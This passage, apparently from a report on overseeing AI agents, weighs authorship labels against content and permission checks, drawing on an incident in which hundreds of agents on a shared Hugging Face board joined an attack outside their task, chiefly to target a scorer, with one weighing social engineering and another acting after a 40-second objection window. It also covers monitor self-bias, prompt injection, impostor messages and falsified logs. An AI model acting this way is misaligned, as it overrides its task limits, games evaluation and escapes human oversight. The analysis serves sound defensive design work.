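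An AI judge may be more lenient towards text written by itself or a closely related model. METR's experience fits that possibility but isn't evidence for it, because METR had no comparison with analysts from another developer. Sol might have been just as lenient towards anyone whose reasoning it read at length. Kakimov and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews found a preference for AI-generated documents, but it also doesn't show whether the system responded to who wrote the pages or to some quality that machine-written pages share.

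A fair test would give one monitor the same transcript several times and change only the stated author. The label could make the monitor more careful, or it could reveal that the monitor is judging its own work and increase its bias. Until somebody has tested a particular monitor, the cautious choice is to store the author's identity in the run record and keep it out of the monitor's context window. People reading the verdicts could then check whether the monitor is easier on some models than on others. Hiding the name may not prevent bias, though, because the monitor might recognise a familiar style.

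### Checking content and permissions instead

There is a serious argument that overseers should worry less about authorship, because harmful commands and false claims are just as harmful or false whoever wrote them. If software limits what each agent may do and checks each action before the agent takes it, the author's identity hardly matters. These checks also keep working after an authorship label is lost.

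The Hugging Face attack largely supports this argument. The agents knew where the messages came from. Many were delighted to have found other agents, so they would have learned nothing new from a label saying "written by an AI agent". They also often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time quickly joined anyway.

Orders from other agents don't seem to have been the main reason for joining. METR's analysts looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and noted every motive they could find. They tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer, 25 with an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 with a wish to help other agents. METR didn't check these tags in detail.

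Better barriers would have helped far more than labels. If the repository had kept its users separate, the board couldn't have existed there. Blocking outside connections would have stopped the attack, no matter who proposed it.

Checks on content are less dependable when the agents do the checking themselves. One agent with access to someone's email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent objected that this was social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

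Some failures can't be detected from a message's content. The agents managed shared work with short messages such as "HOLD" and "GO", and a dangerous "GO" from an impostor reads the same as a proper one from the agent in charge. Permissions help only if the software can identify the sender. The accidental impersonation on 13 July was a failure of this kind, and the agents themselves responded with signatures.

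Repeated claims cause a similar problem. A false belief that the scorer would read transcripts shaped days of work by hundreds of agents. According to METR, the agents got this belief from reading the ExploitGym paper, which describes such a check. OpenAI hadn't implemented it. An agent new to the board would have seen many others treat the claim as settled. With a record of sources, it could have seen that their agreement added very little evidence beyond the paper.

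| Failure | Check on content or permissions | Record of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses a stolen password | Can block the action | Shows who supplied the password |
| A web page contains a hidden command | Can block the resulting action | Shows that the user didn't ask for it |
| An impostor sends "GO" | Finds nothing wrong with the text | Shows that the agent in charge didn't send it |
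| Many agents repeat one unchecked claim | May find each message plausible | Shows that they share a source |
| An agent falsifies its own log | Can keep the agent away from the log | Is wrong if it relies on that log |

The two approaches also overlap. FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues that blocks risky actions based on untrusted data, is a permission check, but it needs a label to identify which data is untrusted. Wang and colleagues note that the same retrieved passage in the same run is evidence to researchers who study citations and a possible source of contamination to security engineers.

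The labels for a permission check can be coarse. Software that has to stop a web page from triggering a payment needs to know only that the text came from outside, not which model wrote it. An investigator needs much more detail, but can wait for it. OpenAI could have prevented most of the damage in July without knowing which agent had written any message. METR needed more than a thousand transcripts and about $400,000 worth of computing to find out how the attack had developed.
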